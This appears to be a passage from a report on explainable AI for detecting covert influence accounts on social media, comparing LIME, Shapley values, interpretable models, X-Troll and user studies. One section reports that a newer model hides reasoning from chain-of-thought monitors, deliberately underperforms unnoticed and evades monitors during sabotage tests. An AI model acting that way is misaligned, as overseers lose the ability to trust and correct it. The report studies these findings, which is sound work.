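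But it is equally true that the detector would not have flagged her if she had posted at other times, since her score would then have been 0.40. A real account may have dozens of true counterfactuals. Programs such as DiCE search for small changes that reverse the decision, but somebody still has to choose which ones to put in the file, and a vendor might prefer the one that sounds most suspicious. Counterfactuals also show how to avoid a flag, which adds to the risk of sending them to account owners.

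RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) covers random parts of an image, has the model score each masked version, and rates each part by the average score when that part was visible. The ratings form a *saliency map*, a heat map of the areas that mattered most. If a detector judged a profile photograph to be AI-generated, the map might highlight the left ear. An analyst would then know where to look but not whether the model had reacted to the ear's shape, the lighting or a blurred edge.

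The same calculation works on Leyla's account if the software hides each feature half the time. Her average score is 0.50 when the posting times are visible and 0.60 when the phrases are. Removing one feature at a time, a method called *feature ablation*, gives another pair of numbers.

| Method | Posting times | Reused phrases | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.60 | Fall in the score when only this feature goes |
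| LIME (each removal halves the weight) | 0.30 | 0.50 | Coefficient in the best-fitting sum |
| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.45 | Average rise over all orders |
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.60 | Average score when the feature is visible |

All of these numbers come from the same four scores, and none is a mistake. They measure different things, so a buyer who compares one vendor's "0.45" with another's "0.60" may think the two detectors differ when they behave identically.

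An *uncertainty estimate* measures how certain a model's score is but doesn't explain the score. One way to get an estimate is to train the detector ten times on slightly different samples and compare the results. If Leyla's ten scores range from 0.78 to 0.82, they are consistent. If they range from 0.40 to 0.98, her account may be unlike most of the training data, which is a good reason for an analyst to review it early. But her scores could be consistent and still wrong if none of the samples contained many volunteers from organised campaigns.

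### A chess network as a stand-in

There is little direct military evidence on these methods. In a demonstration for NATO, Govaers applied LIME to a 12-layer neural network for chess. The game stood in for hybrid operations, in which a state combines military force with means such as propaganda and cyberattacks. Chess is an understandable choice because it is a contest between two sides and needs no classified data. The demonstration usefully showed that an engineer can use LIME to explain a single output of a deep network in such a contest, but chess lacks most of what makes influence operations hard to explain.

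A chess position is already divided into parts that people recognise. An engineer can remove a knight and have the model evaluate the remaining position, and a player will understand the result. Removing "evening posting" from an account is much vaguer, because the posts have to be moved to another time of day. Chess players also see the whole board and play by fixed rules, whereas an analyst watching a network of accounts does not know which accounts belong to the opponent, or whether there is an opponent at all.

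Bad explanations are also easier to spot in chess, because a strong player can examine the position and other programs can play it out thousands of times. Nobody can replay an election to find out whether a message to "segment 7" would have worked, so the chess demonstration is weak evidence that LIME would help a planner choose an audience. It is somewhat more relevant to an account detector, because investigators can sometimes find out afterwards whether the detector was right.

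### Explanations in the targeting cycle

In a concept paper on cyber operations, Maathuis considers where explanations belong in the military targeting cycle, which has six phases: setting objectives, developing targets, analysing capabilities, the commander's decision, planning and executing the mission, and assessing its effects. She sorts explanations by when they are produced and gives an example of each kind.

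| When the explanation arises | Example | Phases |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone builds the model | Exploring data on several targets to find their common weak point | III and IV |
| While building it | A decision tree whose rules show why an action is proportionate or not | IV and V |
| After building it | A post-hoc account of a neural network that analyses a computer network for possible targets | II |

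If somebody nominated Leyla's account for action, it would enter in Phase II, which produces a prioritised list. An explanation is valuable this early because staff can still remove a name easily, but any errors in it carry over into the later phases. By Phase IV, a commander may see only "reused phrases, evening activity" beside an account, with no sign that a different baseline would have produced a different reason. The file would have to include the explanation along with the method and settings that produced it.

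Maathuis wants an interface that shows why a system chose one option over another and when it will fail. LIME and Shapley values help explain why a detector flagged an account, and a counterfactual shows what would have kept the account from being flagged. None of these methods predicts when the detector will fail, and an uncertainty estimate does so only partly. Maathuis also proposes that explanations represent the system's actions, be clear and useful to their audience, and improve users' understanding without slowing the system down. The criteria are sensible, but she gives no test or pass mark for any of them. Civilian researchers have gone further in assessing whether an explanation represents what the system did.

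### Whether the explanation matches the model

An explanation can be *plausible*, meaning it looks reasonable to a reader, without being *faithful* to what produced the output. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses two common tests for text classifiers. *Sufficiency* tests whether the highlighted words alone can reproduce the prediction. *Comprehensiveness* tests whether the explanation highlighted everything that mattered, by hiding those words and measuring how far the prediction moves. Suppose an explanation of Leyla's flag highlights only the reused phrases. Hiding them lowers her score from 0.80 to 0.20, so the explanation does well on comprehensiveness. But the phrases alone give a score of only 0.40, too low for a flag, so it fails on sufficiency.

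The early evidence for LIME's faithfulness was good. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on simple classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten features for any case, so they knew which features LIME should identify. It recovered more than 90% of them. This was a fair first test but an easy one, because people can understand such simple classifiers without LIME.

Recent results are more mixed. Pereira and colleagues tested three methods on 32 sets of tabular data, using a measure that runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the explanation fully matches the model. They grouped the results by the models' performance. On cases that every model got right, LIME's group averages ranged from −0.08 to 0.28, and Kernel SHAP's from 0.28 to 0.57. Feature ablation scored above 0.8 throughout, but the measure favours it because both work by altering features. LIME's settings may also have lowered its scores.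 Pereira and colleagues used 200 altered copies per case and a narrow neighbourhood, while Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies in their tests.

Faithfulness tended to be lower on cases that every model got wrong, especially for LIME. If influence detectors behave the same way, their explanations would be least faithful for mistaken flags like Leyla's, which would make oversight harder.

The order of the methods reverses on other data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME each failed its faithfulness test in 6% of cases on California house-price data. On wine-quality data, SHAP failed in 26% of cases and LIME in 20%. A unit therefore cannot assume that a published ranking will hold for its own detector.

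One measure of how well LIME's simple model fits is R², roughly the share of the variation in the detector's scores that the simple model reproduces. It is 0.94 in Leyla's two-feature example, with each removal halving the weight. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* reports a median of 0.545 in its experiments, with about a fifth of the explanations below 0.5. Those explanations miss more than half of the detector's local behaviour, and an analyst could not tell this from a bare list of features. The software could print the fit beside every explanation, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in 2016.

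*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) used a stricter test that would suit an inspector. If an explanation gives the real reason for a decision, other cases that match the explanation should receive the same decision. The paper turned LIME explanations into rules and applied them to three credit datasets, where the rules had false-positive rates of 3.3%, 15.7% and 19.8%. An inspector told that the detector flagged Leyla for reused phrases would make the same false-positive error if she expected it to flag the volunteer who posts at noon.

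Turning the numbers into prose adds another step that can go wrong. *NotAI.AI* (2026) describes a detector of AI-generated text in which a language model writes a summary of the strongest TreeSHAP contributions. Two other language models judged 500 summaries and found that 98.8% and 95.4% of them, respectively, correctly stated whether each feature pointed towards or away from AI authorship. However, the judges' agreement after allowing for chance was only 0.13, where 1 is perfect, so they mostly objected to different summaries. They also checked the summaries only against the evidence given to the model that wrote them, so a summary could pass even if the detector had wrongly attributed a person's writing to AI.

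The tests can be hard to interpret. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports that for one common type of model, removing the three highest-ranked features changed the prediction almost as much as removing 82. Perhaps those three features largely determined the prediction, or perhaps the test could not distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly and rely on proxies that may capture different aspects of faithfulness. It describes validating these proxies as an open problem. A contract that only requires "faithful explanations" would therefore be hard to enforce, and the buyer would do better to name a test, such as whether accounts that match the stated reason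 are also flagged.

### Whether the explanation stays the same

Several methods use random samples, so two runs on the same account can give different reasons. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measured the problem on four public datasets. They ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases and counted how many of the top-ranked features kept clearly separate scores. With a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. DiCE did so badly that, on data about customers who leave a company, a random ranking was at least as stable as DiCE's in 96% of cases. Each counterfactual DiCE finds may still be true, but a feature ranking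 based on them is unreliable.

SHAP's advantage disappears when the input changes slightly. Pereira and colleagues made small changes to each case and measured how far the explanation moved. Among well-performing models, the average movement in one group was 1.362 for Kernel SHAP and 0.181 for LIME. So SHAP may produce the same explanation for Leyla's account on every run, but a noticeably different one after she posts a few more messages. LIME's smaller movement doesn't prove that its explanations are accurate, since a method that attributed every decision to posting times would be perfectly stable but often wrong.

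Stability also depends on the model and on how much access the engineer has to it. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored LIME's stability on German credit data at 0.791 for a random forest but 0.636 for LightGBM, another tree-based model. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found both LIME and SHAP highly unstable on a neural network, with average scores below the paper's threshold of 0.50. DeepLIFT, which uses the network's internal calculations, was more stable, so a buyer has reason to negotiate for more access than the right to submit test accounts. Better versions of LIME may also help. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports lower and less variable error for its own variant, though an independent comparison would be more convincing.

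A unit can address much of the random variation with existing methods by running the explanation fifty times and recording only the features that keep their rank. If posting times come first in 26 runs and reused phrases in 24, the file should list both without ranking them.

### When features move together

Conti and colleagues note that their framework assumes features are independent near the case being explained, and that this assumption is common in work on explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. Social media accounts rarely satisfy it. For example, someone with a day job posts in the evening and stays silent during working hours, and someone who writes in Persian is more likely to live in Iran's time zone.

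Suppose a third detector raises an account's score from 0.10 to 0.50 if it sees either evening posting or daytime silence. Leyla's account shows both. Removing either habit leaves her score at 0.50 because the other is still there. Feature ablation therefore gives each habit an importance of zero, although together they produce the entire rise of 0.40. Shapley values give each habit 0.20, which adds up to the correct total, but calculating them requires scores for accounts with only one of the habits. If the training data contained almost no such accounts, the detector's scores for them may be arbitrary, which would make the Shapley values unreliable. Someone who knows how these methods query a model can also design one whose explanations mislead a reviewer.

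One remedy is to treat related features as a single feature. If the engineer combines evening posting and daytime silence into "daily rhythm", the combined feature receives the full 0.40, and no implausible account enters the calculation. But combining too many features makes the explanation less informative. Language, posting hours and region also tend to go together, and an engineer who combined all three would avoid many impossible accounts. An inspector would then get one number for all three, and couldn't tell from it whether the detector penalises Persian speakers.

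## Models built to show their reasons

A trained person can follow an interpretable model's own calculation. An inspector could therefore examine an interpretable detector directly to see whether it penalises Persian speakers, without the second calculation that LIME or Shapley values add to an opaque detector.

The simplest kind is a points table. In this invented one, an account that scores 4 or more gets a flag.

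| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Reuses at least five of the network's phrases | 3 |
| Opened in the same week as ten or more of the network's accounts | 2 |
| Posts mainly between eight and eleven at night | 1 |
| Writes mainly in Persian | 1 |

Leyla reuses the phrases and posts in the evening, so she scores 4 and is flagged, but this time anyone can see why. The inspector can also see that a campaigner who copies the handout and posts at noon is flagged if she writes in Persian but not if she writes in Arabic. If he decides that language should not settle a case, the unit can delete the line that scores it.

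The regional analyst can dispute the first line because she recognises the phrases from the organisers' handout. Suppose the unit then subtracts 2 points from accounts whose reused phrases all appear in a published campaign text. Leyla's score falls to 2, but covert accounts that copy the handout also lose 2 points. In the earlier example, 900 covert accounts and 3,000 genuine campaigners fitted Leyla's pattern. If 600 of the covert accounts and 60 of the genuine ones were also opened in the same week as the network's accounts, those 660 still score 4 and stay flagged. Precision within the group rises from 23% to 91%, but the unit no longer flags the other 300 covert accounts. Staff can calculate both effects before changing the rule.

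### The case for readable models

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) give the usual argument for interpretable models, that their explanations are exact while post-hoc explanations are approximate. They report that healthcare, finance and law increasingly use interpretable models because people in those fields have to account for decisions.

Leaving out the second calculation also removes a place where software can fail. While developing the experiments for *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the researchers found that the obvious way of reading LIME's output reversed the sign of every explanation, and they wrote an automatic test for the mistake. A unit that missed it would have told an inspector that the phrases that counted against Leyla counted in her favour.

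An exact explanation can still describe a bad rule, as the first version of the points table did. A table can also contain a term whose reasoning is hidden. If one line read "suspicious tone, 3 points" and a neural network judged the tone, the decision would be as opaque as before, even though the arithmetic was easy to follow. A short rule is also easy to leak, so a force would probably classify it, though the force could still show the rule to an inspector.

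A buyer also has to say what "interpretable" means. Billa and colleagues describe three kinds of interpretable model. A person can work through a *simulatable* model, such as a short decision tree, from start to finish. Each part of a *decomposable* model, such as the points table, is meaningful by itself. In an *algorithmically transparent* model, only the procedure is easy to understand. One such model labels an account by finding the most similar accounts in the training data. Leyla's reviewer would get a list of covert accounts that resemble hers but would not learn which resemblance mattered.

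### What readability costs in accuracy

People who favour black-box models usually say that these models are more accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two studies that tested this. Johansson and colleagues compared models on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks and found that the opaque ones were more accurate only by a limited margin. Bell and colleagues studied public policy problems and found no direct trade-off. They also found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

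*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* compares a black box with an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature. The black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and the interpretable model reached 0.900, where AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper concludes that a black box with post-hoc explanations does well, since it keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of the information the interpretable model would have shown. That loss comes from correlated features, and the paper considers it small at the correlations typical of tabular data. Posting hours, language and region may be more strongly correlated than is typical.

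Newer designs try to close the performance gap with black-box models. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost, a strong black-box method, on two datasets and scored slightly below it on three. These are the developers' own results, and some comparisons use figures from other papers with different training procedures.

Billa and colleagues compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On the 79 classification datasets, no method was reliably best, and the properties of a dataset did not predict which one would perform best. A unit would therefore have to try several methods on its own accounts.

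A small gap can matter when the base rate is low. Suppose an interpretable detector keeps the 90% recall of the earlier example, but its false-positive rate is 1.2% instead of 1%. On a million accounts it flags about 2,000 more ordinary users, adding 500 hours of work at fifteen minutes per flag. But if readable reasons cut the time per flag to under thirteen minutes, the unit would spend less time overall. None of these studies measured the effect of readable reasons on review time, and all of them used civilian data, mostly in tables. Much of the evidence about an account is in its text, which points tables handle poorly.

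### X-Troll

The most relevant attempt to explain a judgment about text is *X-Troll*, a research prototype from Australia (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It reads an account's posts, decides whether the account is a state-sponsored "troll", and writes an explanation. Two members of the team work at the defence department's science agency, which also helped fund the project. X-Troll runs on a language model with billions of weights, so it is not interpretable in the strict sense, but its designers tried to make parts of it correspond to ideas a human expert would use.

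They did this with *adapters*, small sets of extra weights. A language model contains large tables of numbers, and retraining them is expensive. The method used here, LoRA, leaves a table *W* alone and adds the product of two much thinner ones, *B* and *A*:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Only *B* and *A* change in training, so a team can afford several adapters, each for a different task. X-Troll has four.

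- The appraisal adapter comes from *appraisal theory*, a branch of linguistics that studies how people express judgments. It marks whom a post is about, whether the tone is positive or negative, and what kind of person the writer pretends to be.
- The propaganda identification adapter decides whether a post contains propaganda at all.
- The propaganda strategy adapter names the technique, such as loaded language or casting doubt on credible sources.
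- The task adapter learns directly from accounts labelled troll or ordinary, with no theory behind it.

A *gate* then mixes the adapters' outputs, *h*₁ to *h*₄, into one:

*h* = α₁*h*₁ + α₂*h*₂ + α₃*h*₃ + α₄*h*₄, where αₖ = exp(*w*ₖ) / Σ exp(*w*ⱼ)

Each adapter has one learned number *w*, and the formula turns the four numbers into shares that add up to 1. The formula doesn't use the input, although the paper says the gate picks the most informative adapters for each input. Once training ends, Leyla's account and a troll's would get the same mixture.

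The shares differ between campaigns. The strategy adapter has a share of 0.43 for a Russian campaign against NATO, while the appraisal adapter has a share of 0.39 for Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA). Tian and colleagues take this as a sign of different strategic doctrines. That conclusion seems too strong, partly because an adapter with a large share can still contribute little if its output values are small.

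To produce an explanation, a *rationale selector* gives every word or word fragment a score between 0 and 1 and keeps those above 0.5, up to a limit, favouring unbroken phrases. The final decision uses only the selected fragments, but they may not be the real reason for it. The model has already processed the whole timeline, so the numbers representing each fragment also carry information about the surrounding text. A highlighted phrase may therefore stand for something elsewhere in the posts. A language model then turns the selection into a paragraph. In the paper's example, the paragraph includes the claim that an account reports military movements "often without verifiable sources", which a reader could not confirm from a few highlighted phrases.

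The data come from accounts that Twitter banned, with ordinary users collected for comparison.

| Campaign | Trolls | Ordinary users | Posts per troll | Posts per ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, anti-NATO | 70 | 140 | 381 | 264 |
| Russia, IRA | 31 | 100 | 2,223 | 345 |
| China, Xinjiang | 257 | 1,444 | 94 | 247 |

With another 2,000 random users added, trolls make up about 9% of the accounts, far more than a unit would meet in practice. The team held back a fifth of the annotated data for testing, and a fifth of the IRA trolls is about six accounts. The IRA trolls also posted more than six times as much as the users they were compared with. The paper does not mention trimming the histories to equal length, so the amount of text alone may have helped the model.

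Its main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With full training, X-Troll scored 0.885 at detecting trolls and 0.870 at naming their campaign. In the other tests, the models had almost no examples of trolls to learn from.

| Troll detection, F1 | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Troll (on Gemma-7B) | 0.648 | 0.682 | 0.717 |
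| Gemma-7B with ordinary LoRA training | 0.585 | 0.630 | 0.680 |
| MetaTroll, an earlier detector | – | 0.582 | 0.689 |
| GPT-4 with instructions only | 0.523 | 0.571 | 0.618 |

The paper claims a lead of 3.7 points over the best rival with five examples, but the lead is 2.8 points because MetaTroll scored higher than the rival the paper names. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about the language models a unit could buy now.

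When Tian and colleagues then removed the adapters one at a time, F1 fell by 5.0 to 6.3 points for each of the three expert adapters and by 7.5 for the task adapter. The task adapter alone scored 0.801, so adding expert knowledge made the detector considerably better. This is encouraging for anyone who expects explainability to reduce accuracy. But the task adapter, which mattered most, is not based on a theory, so an explanation in terms of loaded language and false personas does not cover what it learned.

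Nobody tested the explanations in the preprint *X-Troll* (2025) with analysts, and the paper reports no test of whether they are faithful to the classifier. A language model rated the written summaries from 1 to 5. According to an appendix, the Gemma version scored 4.90 to 4.95 for fluency but only 3.30 to 3.50 for agreement with the account's posts, so a reader would get polished prose with some doubtful facts. Even a perfect agreement score would not show that a summary is faithful to the classifier. The team could have tested this by hiding the highlighted phrases and checking whether the classifier's output changed.

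The highlights might still help an analyst catch mistakes. In one published example, X-Troll wrongly flagged a genuine user who posted about sanctions, the pandemic and world order. It highlighted the words "human civilization", which would give an analyst good cause to reject the flag. Leyla's case would be harder because her handout probably contains loaded language and casts doubt on the mining company, as honest campaign material often does. The highlights would therefore look like evidence against her.

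### Shared links and copied text

X-Troll reads one timeline at a time. Investigators can also compare accounts to look for coordination, such as shared links, simultaneous posts or copied text. Software can search for these patterns across a million accounts, and a person can then check each result against the posts. If the file lists five links that Leyla's account and another account posted within a minute of each other, an analyst can open the posts and read the times without needing to know how the software works. An inspector can repeat the check years later if the unit kept copies of the posts.

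The evidence can be very strong. If two strangers share the same 20 links, each at a random minute of the day each link comes out, the chance that they post a given link within a minute of each other is about 2 in 1,440. The chance that they do so for five or more of the 20 is less than one in ten billion.

But genuine movements do not post at random. If Leyla's organisers send each link to a group chat at eight in the evening and volunteers repost it within the next ten minutes, a given pair of volunteers will post within a minute of each other 19% of the time. Over 20 links, about one pair in three will have five or more such matches. The software would correctly identify these volunteers as coordinated, but the matches would not show whether a foreign service or a neighbour with a group chat had organised them. Copied text has a similar weakness, because a "share" button on a news site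 can lead thousands of strangers to post the same sentence.

An analyst can look for signs that distinguish volunteers from accounts run by an operator. A public call to post at eight, for example, would explain why volunteers posted at the same time. Volunteers also tend to have little in common outside their cause, so accounts that move together on the mine, a foreign election and a brand of vitamins deserve more suspicion than accounts that agree only about the mine. Operators can adapt by adding random delays or having a language model word the same message in fifty ways. Over time, a lack of coordination evidence will therefore be a weaker sign that accounts are independent, but any evidence that is found will be as easy to check as before.

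### A language model's written reasons

A unit could instead ask a commercial language model to label each account and explain the label. The explanation would be easy to read, but it might not describe what produced the label. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, each to fit the text before it. If it gives the label first, it then writes the kind of reason that usually follows such a label, regardless of what produced the label.

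Asking for the reasoning before the label is better, because the label can then depend on the written *chain of thought*. However, the model still has the account's posts as input and may base the label on those instead. An engineer can test this by adding a note to Leyla's file that a senior officer suspects her. If the label changes from ordinary to covert and the written reasoning mentions only her phrases, the reasoning has left out the cause of the change.

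Developers monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so they have studied how reliable this is. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that called it a valuable but "fragile" way of monitoring AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it deliberately did badly without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

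OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of coded reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and it says Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Outside experts were more worried about future models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) says several feared that Astra's reported "looped" design would encourage competitors to go further, until no human could read a model's reasoning steps.

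None of these tests asked a model to sort social media accounts, and a model that can hide sabotage when told to may still give its real reasons for flagging an account. But the results show that a newer model can be more capable while its written reasoning is a poorer guide to what it is doing. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for adopting new frontier models, a unit could replace its model before anyone had repeated the test involving the officer's suspicion on the new one.

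A safer use is to have the language model cite posts, links and times as evidence. An analyst can check those whether or not they produced the label.

### Telling a system that it is wrong

When the regional analyst recognises the handout, she has information that the detector lacks. Researchers funded by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence call a system's ability to take in such information *tellability*. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) pairs it with explainability, so that the system explains its output and the user can tell it what it has missed. In the paper's example, a camera in a market picks up apparently violent movement, but nearby microphones record rhythmic chanting, and someone who knows the region recognises a harmless dance.

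A follow-up paper, *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (Braines, Cerutti and colleagues, 2020), shows how a user might make such a correction. In its example, a ready-made activity detector connected to a nightclub camera keeps reporting "shotput" and "hammer throw". The user marks both as regular for that camera, and later stages of the software ignore them. Users can also define their own events, such as a bomb attack, defined in one example as an explosion and a siren close together in time and place.

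This is quick because nobody has to retrain the detector, which Braines and colleagues think soldiers would rarely have time to do. But the detector keeps making the same mistake, and the software only hides it. If a man in the nightclub swung an iron bar and the detector called it a hammer throw, nobody would get an alert. Similarly, a unit that told its system to ignore the handout's phrases would protect Leyla, but also every operator who copied those phrases. Each correction therefore needs a name, a date and a reason, so that someone can later find out what it hid.

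The work produced prototypes. Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues built a map of sensors and events and used it in two demonstrations with recordings from live exercises (*An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding*, 2020). They said it could be extended to social media and still planned to test its explanations with people. DAIS ITA, the research partnership behind these projects, ended in 2021. Its summary of the tool that Braines and colleagues used, *Cogni-Sketch*, places the tool at technology readiness level 3 or 4, roughly a laboratory prototype. The code is public, and the summary lists testing the tool's value to different teams as the next step.

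Braines's doctoral thesis, *Human-Agent Knowledge Fusion* (2024), describes a later experiment in which twelve people used the tool to analyse open-source material, including tweets. He reports that they completed the task, which is a fair result for a prototype but does not establish that an analyst's corrections reduce a detector's errors. To test that, researchers would need to give two groups of analysts the same flags, let only one group correct the system, and use accounts whose true owners the researchers knew.

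## Whether explanations help people judge correctly

An analyst who reads "reused phrases, evening activity" beside Leyla's score may find the explanation helpful and still make the wrong decision about her. User studies of explanations often fail to distinguish between four outcomes.

| Outcome | How researchers can measure it | In Leyla's case |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ask people which design they prefer | The analyst prefers the display that highlights phrases |
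| Understanding | Ask how clear the tool is, or have people predict its next output | She can tell that the detector would not flag a volunteer who posts at noon |
| Trust | Ask for a rating, or count how often people follow the advice | She accepts the flag more readily |
| Deciding better | Compare decisions with known right answers | She clears Leyla and still confirms the covert accounts |

Better decisions are the only evidence of better oversight, and more trust can make decisions worse. Suppose that analysts who see only a score confirm 80% of the correct flags and 40% of the wrong ones, and that adding a persuasive explanation raises these rates to 90% and 55%. Whether the explanation improves their decisions depends on what share of the flags is correct.

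| Share of flags that are correct | Right decisions with the score only | Right decisions with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 81% |
| 50% | 70% | 68% |
| 15%, as in the earlier example | 63% | 52% |

Researchers who tested this explanation with an accurate detector would report an improvement. In the unit with 11,780 flags, the same explanation would cause about 1,300 more mistakes. A useful study therefore has to report separately how often people confirm correct flags and how often they confirm wrong ones.

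### Explained flags on a discussion forum

The study closest to account screening comes from civilian research in Germany. Bezzaoui (2025) tested a tool that flags suspected disinformation in online discussions for a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Combating Information Manipulation in the Digital Sphere*. Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues (2025) describe the same project in *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection*. They reviewed 57 papers on how to present explanations to users, and only three dealt with online disinformation.

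The team then showed mock-ups to eight people. According to Chuniversiteit's blog summary, *How explainable AI affects understandability, trust and usability*, all eight preferred the longer of two written explanations and agreed that the tool should highlight the passages it based its classification on.

In July 2024, Bezzaoui recruited 400 people for the main test through an online panel and excluded 56 who failed attention checks. The remaining 344 used a mock discussion of new vaccine technologies with six comments, two of which carried a flag. One group saw only the flags. A second group could click "Read more" for an explanation, and a third also got the tool's confidence score. Everyone then rated the tool from 1 to 7.

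| Median rating | Flag only | Explanation | Explanation and confidence score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.003 |
| Trust | 5.17 | 4.58 | 4.67 | 0.02 |
| Usability | 5.40 | 5.60 | 5.40 | 0.002 |
| Agreement with the flags | 6.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.05 |

The effect size is roughly the share of variation in ranked ratings associated with a person's group, and even the largest is about 5%. The explanations did not make the tool seem clearer, although the eight testers had asked for more detail. Some people may never have clicked "Read more", which would make any effect look smaller.

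Trust fell slightly. Bezzaoui calls the difference between the first two groups significant, but the adjusted p-value in her table is 0.14. That figure is probably an error, because the test statistic beside it implies a value of about 0.02. The result is fragile anyway, because the link between explanations and trust was no longer significant once she controlled for factors such as age and people's general readiness to trust.

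The drop in agreement was more robust. With the same adjustments, people who got an explanation agreed with the flags 0.35 points less than those who saw only the flags, and people who also got a confidence score agreed 0.55 points less. They may have noticed weak reasoning, or the extra text may have confused them. The study doesn't show which, because it measured whether people agreed with the flags, not whether they were right to agree. A fall in agreement is also poor evidence of good judgment, because in a unit where 85% of the flags are wrong, an analyst who rejected every flag unread would be right 85% of the time.

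Earlier experiments have had mixed results. Bezzaoui and colleagues cite a single study, by Mohseni and others, as evidence that explanations can help people assess a model's predictions and that they can lead people to rely on wrong ones. Both findings can be true, because an explanation can make people more willing to accept a model's output whether or not it is correct.

People and AI also detect disinformation better when they work together, according to Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*. That alone is not evidence that explanations help, because a second opinion can be useful even without reasons.

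### The CREST principles

Bezzaoui's participants could read an explanation but could not challenge it. Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2021), in *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis*, treat explanation as a two-way process that builds and maintains common ground. Their report is a conceptual study from the University of Birmingham, funded by CREST, a research centre that is itself partly funded by the UK's security and intelligence agencies.

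In their framework, the person explaining and the person listening must agree on which features matter and why. A feature can matter at three levels. A *cluster* is a group of features that typically occur together, such as evening posts and phrases from the handout. A *belief* is a reason why they occur together, for example that one operator writes for all the accounts. A *policy* justifies the belief and connects it to an action, such as putting the accounts on a watch list. LIME or Shapley values give an analyst the features and perhaps the cluster, but she has to supply the belief herself. The belief in Leyla's case is false, even though the features do occur together.

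The report derives five principles from this framework.

- An explanation should include the relevant causes.
- It should include the features that matter to the situation and to both people's goals.
- It should suit what the listener already knows and wants to find out.
- The listener should be able to take part in it.
- Where necessary, it should give the listener something to act on.

The principle about causes is the hardest for a classifier to meet, because classifiers work by correlation. Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, warn that people may mistake a model's correlations for causes. They also find that developers have paid little attention to letting users dispute an explanation, for example by asking what would happen if a feature were absent. The regional analyst would want to ask that question about the handout.

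An exercise for intelligence analysts shows how people can interpret the same evidence differently. In the exercise, boxes travel by yacht and van. Some items of evidence call the contents "machine parts" or "electricals", while another mentions shoeboxes of white powder. Two analysts can disagree about whether all the boxes hold the same thing, and pointing to the items again will not settle it. One of them has to persuade the other that the labels may be deliberately misleading, perhaps by proposing a forensic test.

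Baber and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Morar and Baber on managing road traffic. Participants chose how to control the flow onto a highway, gave a reason and recorded how they read a chart. They then compared their answers with a computer's, which was sometimes wrong. They often failed to notice that the computer had misread the chart or was dealing with a different ramp, although the chart and the map were on the screen. They had particular trouble when the computer was right more than 80% of the time, because a system that is occasionally wrong needs closer scrutiny than one that is very unreliable or perfect.

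The CREST principles are sensible, but they come from the framework, not from comparing analysts with and without such explanations. CREST's related guide, *AI and system developers*, gives a reason to make that comparison, noting that users find saliency maps intuitive but that the maps leave a mismatch between what people expect of the system and how it performs.

### Advice on enemy aircraft

The largest experiments on automation bias in national security gave people a machine's advice without any explanation. They show how readily people follow such advice, but not whether explanations help people judge it correctly.

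*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser was either extensively tested or "still undergoing testing", and the researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

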